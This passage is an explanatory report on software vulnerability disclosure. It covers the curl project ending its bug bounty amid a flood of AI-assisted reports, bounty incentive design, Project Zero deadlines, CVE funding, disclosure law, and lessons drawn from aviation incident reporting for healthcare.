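curl is free software for transferring data over the internet, with about 30 billion copies in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. After more than six years of paying bounties, it had received almost 600 reports and was getting three or four a week, according to daniel.haxx.se, the blog of its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg. Seven experienced maintainers checked them. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg wrote that only about 5% of that year's reports had described a real vulnerability. Each report occupied three or four people for between half an hour and three hours, so a real one cost somewhere between 30 and 240 hours of checking.

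curl ended its bounty at the end of January 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the new policy, which says that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

Other programmes had similar trouble. The volunteers who maintain Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, received more than 30 invalid reports between 15 December and 15 January, according to the OpenJS Foundation (2026), which supports the project. Submissions to Bugcrowd, a rival of HackerOne, more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and most were false or poor. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* adds that the software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April for the same reason.

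HackerOne gave a different reason for pausing the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that rewarded people who found flaws in open-source software. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* quotes HackerOne as saying that AI was speeding up discovery and upsetting the balance between finding flaws and fixing them. Software companies had paid into the fund since 2012, and it had awarded more than $1.5 million, 80% of it for finding flaws and 20% for fixing them. The pause ended payments for Node.js, which has no bounty budget of its own, as Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains.

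### Better reports made more work

The number of reports to curl fell in the first days after it stopped paying. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026* cautioned that the drop might be temporary, since curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Curl returned to HackerOne in March, still without paying. By April, 15–16% of reports described real vulnerabilities, about the same share as in 2024, and by May curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the 2025 rate. Almost all of them involved AI, according to daniel.haxx.se, but reports of invented flaws had practically disappeared.

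Stenberg mainly credits better tools, and Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* reports that maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js agreed with him. Ending the bounty may also have driven away people who made up flaws for money. Consistent with this, Bugcrowd and Nextcloud both offered money that spring and were still complaining about bad reports. But their products and reporters differ from curl's in many other ways, so the comparison is weak.

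A higher share of valid reports reduces the cost of finding each real flaw, but it can greatly increase the total work. Suppose a project receives N reports a week, and that repairing a valid flaw and writing the public notice takes r hours. The weekly work is then

N × (t + vr).

In the example below, the numbers of reports and the proportions that are valid are close to curl's, but the two hours of checking and 20 hours of repair are invented.

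| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per week (N) | 3.5 | 7 |
| Valid share (v) | 5% | 15% |
| Checking per valid report (t/v) | 40 hours | 13 hours |
| All checking per week | 7 hours | 14 hours |
| Repairs per week | 3.5 hours | 21 hours |
| Total per week | 10.5 hours | 35 hours |

Identifying each valid report takes a third as much effort, but the maintainers have more than three times as much to do. Their workload probably grew by even more than that, because about 43% of curl's reports earlier in 2026 described ordinary bugs, which also need fixing.

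By May, Stenberg was spending almost all his time on security reports, and his wife had told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours. The curl project then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. daniel.haxx.se's *What the bliss taught us* (2026) describes the relief among the maintainers, who could work on features again. Nobody needed an emergency fix, and Stenberg ignored the one report that reached his private address. He could not yet tell whether attackers had used the month to exploit flaws that people would otherwise have reported.

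The reports kept coming, and from 26 October curl asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public so that more volunteers could help assess and fix them. This gives attackers a little longer to use a flaw before most users have the fix. Stenberg writes on daniel.haxx.se that he accepts this risk because the maintainers could not keep up otherwise, and because over 90% of recent submissions were below high severity.

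In November Anthropic, an AI company, sent curl 45 suspected vulnerabilities that its automated scanner had found. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three did not identify a real problem. The last had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. daniel.haxx.se's *curl on OSS-Scanner* acknowledges that curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, so the scanner would have done somewhat better a year earlier. Of the 45 reports, 41 identified something to fix, and 11 of those problems had not yet been fixed when Stenberg wrote.

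The flood has included real vulnerabilities, at least one of them serious. In September a researcher at Anthropic used the same scanner to find one of curl's worst flaws in a long time, which could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine, though only under very unlikely conditions. The maintainers confirmed it within hours and brought their next release forward by two weeks. By mid-November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, nearly all of them after it stopped paying. AI has made flaws much easier to find, and credit and the chance to show off a tool now seem to be enough reward for finding them in software as famous as curl, though more obscure projects may still have to pay.

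### Keeping bad reports out

One remedy is to ask reporters for a deposit and return it if the report is valid. Suppose the bounty is B, the deposit is D and the reporter thinks the report has a chance v of being valid. Ignoring the time it takes to write, sending the report is worthwhile only when

vB > (1 − v)D.

With a bounty of $2,000, a deposit of about $105 would deter someone whose report has a 5% chance of being accepted, while someone who is 80% sure would forfeit only $21 on average. But the company judges the report and gains by rejecting it, so an honest hunter has to trust the company with the deposit as well as the bounty. Stenberg rejected the idea for curl in 2025, when the project still paid bounties, because he thought charging people to report was hostile for an open project and handling the money would be a burden.

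Reputation scores are more common. HackerOne gives each hunter a score called Signal, based on how good their past reports were. A programme can set a minimum score, and hunters below it can send only a few reports, according to HackerOne's *Improving Public Bug Bounty Programs with Signal Requirements*. Node.js set a minimum in January 2026 but still let newcomers without a score report. By 19 February it had barred them too, and it now asks them to contact a maintainer through a chat service, as Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) explains. The quick change suggests that the first version didn't keep out enough bad reports. Barring newcomers can also keep out good reports, since a small group of newcomers found many of the extra flaws after Google raised its rewards in 2024.

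GitHub combined a minimum score with an invitation list. Newcomers to its public programme get up to four reports before the minimum applies. From 27 July 2026, GitHub cut public rewards by at least half at every severity level, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026), and it now pays much more to proven hunters. The figures come from GitHub (2026).

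| Severity | Public reward | Invited hunter's reward | Findings needed for an invitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 | 7 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 | 4 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 | 2 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more | 1 |

This could give some hunters a reason to wait. Someone who finds a high-severity flaw can report it now for $5,000, or first qualify by reporting seven minor flaws and then claim $20,000. A hunter acting only out of self-interest would wait unless the chance of someone else reporting the flaw first was above 75%. GitHub's users would remain exposed while the hunter waited. GitHub has not published results, so it is unclear whether anyone does this or how much the new rules have shortened its queue.

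HackerOne also plans to prioritize severe findings from established hunters, sending them to a human reviewer within hours, according to the newsletter bugbountyworld. This helps if the stated severity is roughly right, but people with weak reports have a reason to exaggerate the severity.

A better check may be to demand a reproducer, a small program that triggers the flaw. The recipient can run it before reading hundreds of lines of explanation. Stenberg says AI tools now often write good reproducers, which used to be a hard part of a bug hunter's job. But a person still has to decide whether the behavior a reproducer triggers matters. Many of the recent reports to curl describe strange combinations of settings that real users are unlikely to choose.

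### What hunters put up with

Bounties also cause problems for the people who search for flaws. Ryan Ellis and Yuan Stevens (2022) interviewed bounty hunters for *Bounty Everything* and describe the work as piecework without the security of a job.

AI tools have made duplicate reports more likely, because people who use the same tools tend to find the same flaws. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, has complained that such duplicates make its security mailing list almost unmanageable. If ten people correctly report the same flaw and each report takes two hours to check, the maintainers spend 20 hours to learn of one flaw, and nine of the ten hunters go unpaid.

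Disputes over severity are hard to avoid when the company rates each flaw and the reward depends on the rating. At GitHub's public rates, rating a flaw low rather than medium saves the company $1,750. Even an organisation that pays no rewards has a reason to be strict, because each vulnerability it confirms requires a public notice. curl has openly raised its standard for low-severity flaws, partly to reduce work for itself and for the many organisations that install its updates.

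Bug hunters have few places to appeal. In February 2026, someone appealed to MITRE, which oversees the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, after curl classed their report as an ordinary bug. MITRE asked curl for its reasons in February, May and June, got much the same answer each time, and then agreed with curl. The decision took more than four months and concerned only the catalogue, since there was no bounty.

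Even an accepted report may not bring prompt payment. Blizine (2026) describes a hunter, Ciolek, who expected about $8,500 for two flaws that had already been fixed. He heard nothing from HackerOne for months, until a journalist asked about the case and the company blamed a backlog. Another hunter received $297, less than expected, because the rates changed after he submitted his report. These are only two cases, but they fit broader research. Akgul, Eghtesad, Elazari and colleagues (2023) surveyed and interviewed hunters for *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* and found that communication problems, including slow replies and disputes, were their biggest difficulty.

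Many programmes also forbid hunters to publish their findings without permission. This can protect users until a fix is ready, but it can also hide a company's failures. In 2016 two men stole data on 57 million Uber riders and drivers and demanded money. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty, and the men signed agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joseph Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime.

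### Buyers who want the flaw to stay secret

A hunter may also be able to sell the flaw to someone who wants to use it. Brokers buy exploits, which are working methods of attack, and sell them to governments for spying or police work. In 2016 Apple announced a bounty of up to $200,000, and within weeks a broker called Zerodium was offering up to $1.5 million for a way to take over an iPhone remotely. Apple has since raised its top reward to $2 million.

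A company can repair a flaw from a good description, but a broker needs a reliable attack, which may take several flaws and months of extra work. Brokers often pay in instalments that stop if the maker repairs the flaw, so the seller has a reason to keep quiet even after the sale. Most of the flaws that companies buy through bounties, such as a mistake on one company's website, would interest few governments. But for the most dangerous flaws, a company may have to compete with a buyer who has a state's budget.

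The harm from keeping a flaw secret depends partly on how soon someone else finds it. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) studied more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, mostly in browsers and phone software, and estimated that someone else independently found 15–20% of them within a year. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) drew on over 200 secret exploits and estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws a year. At a constant rate of 5.7% a year, about 75% of flaws would still be secret after five years, compared with about 33% at 20% a year.

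The estimates differ partly because they come from different samples. Flaws reported to companies tend to be in places where many others are looking, while the secret exploits came from skilled specialists and may have been harder to find. The lower figure also leaves out anyone else who found one of the flaws and kept it secret.

Both studies predate the current AI tools. In February 2026 the security lead of Node.js argued that the AI-assisted reports it received were so similar that their findings were effectively public already, and proposed handling reports in the open. If that is right, the old rediscovery rates are much too low for flaws that AI finds easily. A government that keeps such a flaw secret leaves its citizens exposed to anyone with the same tool, and a company gains less by keeping a report private while it prepares a fix.

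### Paying for the wrong things

Bounties can also steer hunters towards easy flaws. Suppose a hunter has a 50% chance of finding a low-severity flaw in five hours, or a 5% chance of finding a critical one in 100 hours. At GitHub's public rates, the first search earns an average of $25 an hour and the second $5. With these invented chances, the critical reward would have to rise to $50,000 for the two searches to pay equally well. GitHub's higher rates for invited hunters do not solve this by themselves, because they quadruple the lowest reward but triple the basic critical one.

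A programme's scope, the list of products and flaws it pays for, creates a similar problem. Akgul and colleagues found that hunters distinguished programmes mainly by scope. A company has good reason to exclude a system that testing might break, but hunters then have little reason to examine it, and attackers can still target it. Old or fragile systems may therefore get the least attention from hunters.

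A company can also use a bounty as a cheap substitute for internal testing. curl's experience suggests that this is a poor use of money when software can find many of the flaws. In October 2025, its maintainers finished working through 809 suspected problems from two AI tools, and about 15% led to repairs, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*. A company that runs such tools before it opens a bounty can avoid reading duplicate reports of the flaws they find, and can save the bounty money for flaws they miss.

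None of this helps if nobody has time to fix the flaws. Stenberg has asked companies that use curl to pay for more developers. During the July pause, the curl project kept handling security problems for customers with paid support contracts. This gave worried companies a good reason to buy a contract, but no new customers signed up.

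## What makes a company fix a reported flaw and tell others?

Someone who reports a software flaw usually wants a prompt fix and credit for finding it. The company that makes the software wants time to write the fix and as little publicity as possible. Users want protection, which may only require a warning so they can switch off whatever is affected until a fix arrives. A bounty does not resolve this conflict, because the company can pay for a report and then do nothing about it.

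### From secrecy to deadlines

In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disabled a large part of the early internet. The US Defense Department's research agency responded by funding the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. People who found a flaw could report it to CERT/CC, which told the software's maker and usually kept the flaw secret until there was a fix, so makers had little reason to hurry. From 1993 frustrated researchers published full details of flaws on a mailing list called Bugtraq. This warned users and embarrassed the makers, but it also gave attackers the details.

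Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder tells the maker privately first and publishes after a fix or a deadline. In 2000, CERT/CC announced that it would normally publish flaws 45 days after the first report, with or without a patch. CERT/CC also helps when one flaw affects products from dozens of makers, since a lone finder would struggle to contact them all and get them to publish on the same day.

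Two international standards describe how a company should handle a reported flaw. ISO/IEC 29147 covers dealings with outsiders, such as receiving reports and publishing advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers confirming and fixing the flaw internally. Neither sets a deadline, so a company can follow both and still take a long time to act.

### Ninety days with Project Zero

Project Zero is a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used products, including those of other companies. Its researchers had earlier spent more than a decade letting makers choose when to publish flaws. Makers took over six months to fix many flaws and never fixed others, according to Google Project Zero (2019), so the team began to set deadlines.

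On the first day, Google's Project Zero privately sends the product's maker a technical description of the flaw and notice that it will publish the details. If the maker releases a fix within 90 days, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing so that users can install it. If the maker misses the deadline, Project Zero publishes anyway, unless it has agreed to a grace period because a fix is due within 14 days. When attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days and the grace period is three. The table applies these rules, from Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, to several cases.

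| Type of flaw | Fix released | Details published |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Day 47 | Day 77 |
| Ordinary | Day 83 | Day 113 |
| Ordinary, with a grace period | Day 100 | Day 120 |
| Ordinary | None by day 90 | Day 90 |
| Under attack | Day 5 | Day 35 |
| Under attack, with a grace period | Day 9 | Day 37 |
| Under attack | None by day 7 | Day 7 |

If the maker replies that it will not fix the flaw, Project Zero publishes the details without waiting, along with its own assessment of the reply. A maker therefore gains nothing by dismissing a report to get rid of it.

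A publication deadline makes delay more expensive for the company. Suppose a company can fix a flaw in 30 days for $200,000, by taking engineers off other work, or in 120 days for $50,000. Until it is fixed, the flaw does $5,000 of expected harm a day, of which the company bears $1,000. The slow fix costs the company $170,000 in total and the fast one $230,000, so it chooses the slow one, although the fast one would save the company and its users $300,000 overall. If the flaw were published on day 90, and the company's own loss then rose to $5,000 a day because its customers could see the flaw, the slow fix would cost it $290,000 and it would choose the fast one.

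These numbers are invented, but *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* reaches the same conclusion with a formal model. In the model, makers typically patch later than is best for everyone, and an authority can speed them up by shortening the time before publication. Allowing more time in the model does not always produce a better patch.

Project Zero gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. By 29 July 2025, makers had fixed 95.5% of the 2,131 flaws under this deadline before publication. Since February 2015, when the team introduced a 14-day grace period, makers have fixed 85% of flaws within 90 days and another 12% within the grace period. One maker responded 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled how often it released security updates.

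These figures show that most makers can meet the deadline, but not how fast the same makers would have been without one. Project Zero acknowledges that some companies fix the flaws it reports before those reported without a deadline, so some of the speed may come from delaying fixes for flaws that other people report. A deadline also doesn't give a maker more engineers. The volunteers who maintain curl already wanted to fix its flaws, and they still had to stop accepting reports for a month.

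Google itself sometimes misses the deadline. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed six of that year's reports as overdue, five of them for Google's own Pixel phones or Android software. The oldest dated from March. Makers had dealt with 57 other reports from that year, half of them within 42 days, though the 42-day median will probably rise as slower fixes for recent reports arrive.

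That public list is part of a trial that began in July 2025. A chip maker may fix its software months before phone makers pass the fix to their customers. Willis (2025), announcing the trial for Project Zero, calls this delay the "upstream patch gap". Project Zero now publishes the maker's name, the product and the deadline about a week after each report, without technical details, so that a phone maker knows to ask its supplier about a fix. It is too early to tell whether this works. The list gives a date for the fix reaching a user's device for only 11 of the 57 closed reports.

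In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) liked the extra pressure the trial put on makers but worried that a notice with no indication of severity would cause needless alarm. He also pointed out that Google benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. NASA has no such conflict of interest when it receives pilots' reports. Publishing Google's own missed deadlines helps a little, since outsiders can check whether the team treats Google like other companies.

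### Does publicity speed up patches?

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq, to compare how long software makers took to patch publicly known flaws with how long they took when only the maker knew. It estimated that disclosure made a maker 137% more likely to release a patch at any given moment, and that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

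For example, if a maker had a 1% chance of releasing a patch each day while the flaw was secret, disclosure would raise that daily chance to about 2.4%, and the chance of a patch within 30 days from 26% to 51%. The effect is large, but about half of such flaws would still be unpatched a month after disclosure.

Makers also patched severe flaws sooner, and open-source projects were faster than companies that kept their code private. Makers took longer to patch flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. Arora and colleagues suggest that makers valued CERT/CC's analysis and communicated better with it. If so, a trusted intermediary speeds up repairs even without a threat. CERT/CC may also have picked flaws that makers would have fixed quickly anyway.

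The study's main weakness is that the flaws made public were not chosen at random. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software engineering data, plotted the researchers' figures for 2001–2003 without adjusting for other differences and found that the public flaws stayed unpatched for longer. This could be because finders reported the most dangerous flaws privately and makers fixed those first. The estimated benefit of disclosure therefore depends on how well the researchers adjusted for such differences. The data also date from before most software updated itself.

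Investors give companies another reason to have a patch ready. Telang and Wattal (2005) found in *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors* that a software maker's share price fell by about 0.6% on average when someone announced a flaw in its product, and fell further if there was no patch. A company that knows when a flaw will be published can avoid some of that loss by finishing the patch before then.

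### Does publication help attackers?

Attackers can read advisories too. *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2004) found that disclosure brought faster patches but also more attacks, though the attacks became less frequent over time. Whether users gain overall depends on how much sooner the patch arrives and how many of them install it.

Keeping the details secret after a fix does not help much, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the maker changed. Publishing a flaw that has no fix is harder to justify, but Project Zero argues that it makes little difference to attackers, since it usually reveals only one of the several flaws that a complete attack requires. Anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the attack could probably have found a different flaw, and makers usually release a patch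 soon after missing a deadline.

Project Zero has an interest in this conclusion and offers no count of attacks to support it. The argument also depends on how hard it is to turn a description into a working attack. AI tools have probably made that easier, though they have also made secrecy less useful. The case for publishing is strongest when attackers are already using a flaw, because users then learn far more from the details than attackers do.

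Project Zero sometimes makes exceptions to its deadline. By July 2025 it had extended the deadline for 10 of 2,103 flaws. It waited 216 days to publish Spectre and Meltdown, which were flaws in the design of computer processors, and 136 to 174 days for four flaws that let attackers take over certain phone modems from the internet.

### A common name for each flaw

People can act on a warning only if they can tell which flaw it describes. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a component buried in thousands of products. Days later the first fix proved incomplete, leaving a second flaw to repair. A public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) lists the two flaws separately, as CVE-2021-44228 and CVE-2021-45046. A hospital can use these numbers to match a government warning with its suppliers' advisories and its own scan results, and to check whether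 it has installed both fixes.

MITRE has run the catalogue since 1999 with US government funding, which now comes through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Software makers and other approved organisations assign most of the numbers. In 2021 CISA began listing flaws that attackers were known to be using, and ordered federal civilian agencies to fix each one by a set date. Agencies would find that order very hard to follow if every supplier had its own name for the same flaw.

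The catalogue nearly stopped in April 2025. MITRE said it would add no new entries after 16 April, when its contract ran out, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* reports that CISA extended the $57.8 million contract by 11 months at the last moment. CISA later said the problem had been contract administration, not a lack of money. That is not very reassuring, since it means one agency's paperwork almost halted a service used around the world.

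Funding for the CVE programme now looks safer. Brumfield (2026) reports in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* that CISA and MITRE renegotiated the contract to remove the looming expiry date, and that the programme seems to have its own protected line in CISA's budget. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program*, describes a plan to write CISA's role into law through the annual defence bill. Officials have warned that rigid rules could make it harder for the programme to adapt.

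The programme must also handle a large number of newly discovered flaws. It published more than 67,000 entries between the start of 2026 and 18 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). CISA released a plan for better records that month but set no targets or deadlines. According to *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026), outside experts were sceptical, partly because the plan did not deal with how records identify the affected software. A hospital that knows a flaw's number still has to work out which of its products have the flaw.

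### Promises not to sue

Finders also need some assurance that they will not be taken to court for reporting a flaw. In August 2008 three MIT students planned a conference talk on flaws in the fare cards of Boston's transport authority. The authority sued them under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a judge blocked the talk. Another judge lifted the ban ten days later, after the conference had ended. Meanwhile, the authority had drawn attention to the flaws and attached the students' confidential report to its public court filings.

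That law forbids access to a computer without authorisation, and it is often unclear whether a tester has it. Copyright law creates another risk because it bans breaking digital locks on protected works, which can include the software in a car or a medical device. The US Copyright Office's rules exempt good-faith security research, but the exemption must be renewed every three years.

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the hacking law for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, who take care to avoid harm, and who use what they learn mainly to make that kind of product safer. It does not cover people who demand money to keep a flaw quiet. The government could withdraw the policy, as it could the FAA's waiver of penalties. The policy also does not stop state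 prosecutors from bringing charges or companies from suing.

A company can remove much of the remaining legal risk to testers with a safe harbour. The company usually authorises any testing within its published rules and promises not to sue testers for breaking digital locks or breaching terms of service that conflict with those rules. Many companies also promise that, if someone else sues the tester, they will confirm that they had given permission. In return, testers must avoid other people's data, stop once they have shown that the flaw exists, and give the company time to fix it.

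A company's safe harbour binds only the company itself, not a supplier whose server a tester strays onto. Its conditions can also give the company control over publication, because a tester who publishes early may lose the protection. A safe harbour that allows publication after a fixed period avoids this problem.

### When the law requires a report

All these arrangements let the maker keep quiet about a flaw that no outsider has found. In Europe this changed on 11 September 2026, when the reporting duties in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act took effect. *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) notes that until then companies had disclosed flaws mainly voluntarily.

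Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU must report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe incident that affects a product's security. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a maker has 24 hours after learning of the problem to send a first warning and 72 hours to send fuller details. It must then send a final report within two weeks of a fix being ready for an exploited flaw, or within a month for an incident.

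The maker files each report once, on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to the national response team in the maker's home country, which normally passes it to the teams in every other country where the product is sold. The first team can delay sharing a report in exceptional circumstances, because a list of unfixed flaws already under attack would be very valuable to a thief.

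The threshold leaves out most of what bounty hunters find. The duty applies only when there is "reliable evidence" of malicious use (ComplexDiscovery, 2026), so a stranger's report of a dangerous flaw does not trigger it by itself. Makers may also have a reason not to look too hard for signs of an attack. Enforcement may be weak at first, because the section on fines, like most of the regulation, applies only 15 months after the duty started.

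The United States passed a similar law in 2022, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), but it is not yet in force. It covers attacks on organisations such as hospitals and power companies, rather than flaws in products. These organisations would have to report a substantial incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24. CISA's 2024 proposal would apply to about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).

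CISA missed the October 2025 legal deadline for the final CIRCIA rule and sent it to the White House for review a year later. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reported that it was still pending on 11 November. Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) notes that, for now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

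CIRCIA pairs the duty to report with protection, an idea borrowed from aviation. Regulators may not penalise an organisation based on information they have only because of its report, and claimants cannot use the report as evidence in a lawsuit. Claimants can still use what they learn elsewhere, so a company that reports an attack may be sued over it.

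## What happened when other fields copied aviation's reporting?

In 2003 England's National Health Service opened the National Reporting and Learning System, which collected staff reports of events that had harmed patients or could have. *A Safety-II Perspective on Organisational Learning in Healthcare Organisations* puts its total at over 4 million reports. At the time, aviation's ASRS held about 1.25 million, though it had opened 27 years earlier. But according to the same article, long-term studies offer little evidence that care became safer. Railways and computer security have also copied aviation, on a smaller scale and with different results.

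### How much harm do hospitals hear about?

The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000) began the American push for reporting in hospitals. It recommended mandatory reports of serious harm and voluntary, confidential reports of lesser events. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for veterans, made the closest copy of ASRS. Connell describes the department's May 2000 agreement with NASA, under which NASA would handle reports from hospital staff much as it handled reports from pilots. Federal law strongly protected the department's safety data from lawyers' demands. Researchers at the University of Texas tried a version of ASAP for nurses at three hospitals.

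Most hospitals copied less of the aviation model. Many ask staff to report to their own managers, who may be the people they least want to tell.

In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department estimated that hospital reporting systems had captured only 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. Investigators found the harm in medical records, then asked the hospitals whether anyone had reported it. Staff had not recognized most of the missing events as something to report. By contrast, Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft get reported. These collisions are easier to notice because they leave marks on the aircraft, whereas harm from a drug error can look like the patient's illness getting worse.

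The true share of harm that staff report may be even lower than 14%, because a review of medical records finds only the events that somebody wrote down, as Wald and Shojania point out in *Incident Reporting*. Reports from doctors are especially lacking. *Barriers to Incident Reporting by Physicians*, a survey of surgeons, describes their lack of engagement as a critical limit on the quality of reports.

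A low reporting rate would matter less if the reports that did arrive made care safer. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, describes reports that helped hospitals correct a fault, but says no study clearly shows that reporting systems reduce errors. *Duties of Candour in Healthcare* says that reviews have consistently found little evidence of improvement. This lack of evidence doesn't quite prove that reporting has failed in healthcare, since nobody has isolated its effect in aviation either, though reports in aviation have led to many specific repairs.

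### Did medicine copy the wrong part?

In *The problem with incident reporting*, Carl Macrae, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, argues that hospitals copied aviation's collection of incident reports but neglected the investigations that had made those reports useful. Even at British Airways, which had 47 filing cabinets full of past investigations in 1989, most of the records were only of historic interest. An airline's safety team treats a report as a reason to find out what happened. It expects the first account to be incomplete and often wrong, so it doesn't ask for much detail on the form. The team is independent of the managers whose work it examines and reports directly to the board.

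English hospitals asked for reports of any unintended event that harmed a patient or could have. Falls made up about a fifth of the 1.7 million reports that Macrae discusses. Reading every report for five minutes would occupy about 83 people for a year, and investigating each one for 40 hours would occupy about 40,000 people for a year. Someone therefore has to choose which events to investigate. To make that easier, Macrae would ask staff to report particular warning signs, such as missing equipment, while keeping a category for anything else. He also argues that hospitals shouldn't treat a rising number of reports as a success, because repeated reports of the same event suggest that staff are reporting well but nobody is learning from the reports.

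Charles Billings, the physician who designed ASRS, had given similar advice in the late 1990s, before most of these systems existed. He told a patient safety workshop that counting incidents was a waste of time, but two or three good accounts can show that a problem exists. A pilot once reported to ASRS that it had been a struggle to keep a Lockheed airliner level after take-off from Los Angeles. Two panels on one wing had been sticking up since before the aircraft left the ramp, and no cockpit instrument showed it. Analysts understood why this had happened and phoned the people who needed to know without waiting for a second report.

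This depended on having analysts who knew the work as well as the people reporting to them. Billings warned that a reporting system could not run on "a couple of clerks and a keypunch operator". He also doubted that medicine's main problem was a shortage of reports. Hospitals already knew about repeated mishaps with potassium chloride and with vincristine, a cancer drug, so he asked what was stopping them from acting. He didn't expect mandatory reporting to help much, because people find ways around it. Colorado, for example, had received 17 reports in two years.

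Billings said the worst mistake of his 40-year career was to assume that the FAA wanted ASRS because the head of the FAA had asked for it. The enforcement staff had no say in the decision and resented the promise of immunity, which led to delay, resistance to recommendations and sometimes ridicule. He concluded that a scheme needs the agreement of everyone who will have to act on its findings.

That advice is easy to miss in a description of how ASRS works. *Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Hooey, 2021), a presentation on applying the model elsewhere, lists the system's important characteristics, including confidentiality, protection from punishment, an independent recipient, expert readers and rapid alerts. All of them concern getting warnings and passing them on. In aviation, manufacturers, airlines and accident investigators were already used to acting on those warnings. A hospital could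 copy the whole list and still have nobody responsible for finding the cause of a problem and changing how the ward works.

Huw Williams, Alison Cooper and Andrew Carson-Stevens replied to Macrae that hospitals had more to gain from analysing incident reports. In his *Author response* (2015), Macrae agreed that advanced methods can reveal the causes of common events and help hospitals set priorities, but said that the focus on collecting and analysing data was still distracting many hospitals from making improvements. *The Rise of Patient Safety-II* also defends learning from reports, noting that the same harms, such as falls, drug errors and pressure sores, recur every year in many countries. But hospitals already know about those harms, so another 100,000 reports of falls will probably teach them little.

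A different reply came from the Netherlands, where hospitals investigate their own serious incidents and the health inspectorate assesses how well they do it. Leistikow, Mulder and colleagues, writing as Dutch inspectors and regulators, argue in *Learning from incidents in healthcare* (2016) that the value of an investigation lies in what the hospital's staff learn by doing it. On this view, a national database matters much less than Macrae's opponents suppose. Charles Vincent had already argued in *Incident reporting and patient safety* (2007) that studying a few incidents thoroughly is probably worth more than skimming many.

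In a 2009 post on The Health Care Blog, the American physician Robert Wachter said that medicine had gained from aviation's checklists, teamwork and simulators, but had been wrong to embrace incident reporting unquestioningly. He pointed out that airline crashes make the news anyway, so ASRS can concentrate on near misses. A hospital's reporting system also has to capture cases in which patients were harmed.

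Macrae's explanation seems the most convincing, because it accounts for both the millions of reports and the lack of visible results. But it still rests mostly on reasoning about how the systems work. Testing it would require comparing hospitals that investigate a few events deeply with similar hospitals that collect everything.

England acted on part of Macrae's criticism in 2017, when it opened the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch, modelled on the bodies that investigate air accidents. Macrae was not a neutral observer, because he had advised the parliamentary committee that recommended a national investigator. The plans included a "safe space" in which staff could speak frankly because investigators would not pass on everything they said, even to the patient's family. *Duties of Candour in Healthcare* objects that this asks families to give up part of the truth for a benefit that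 nobody has demonstrated, and reports that a member of the branch's advisory panel conceded the point.

### Did close-call reports prevent derailments?

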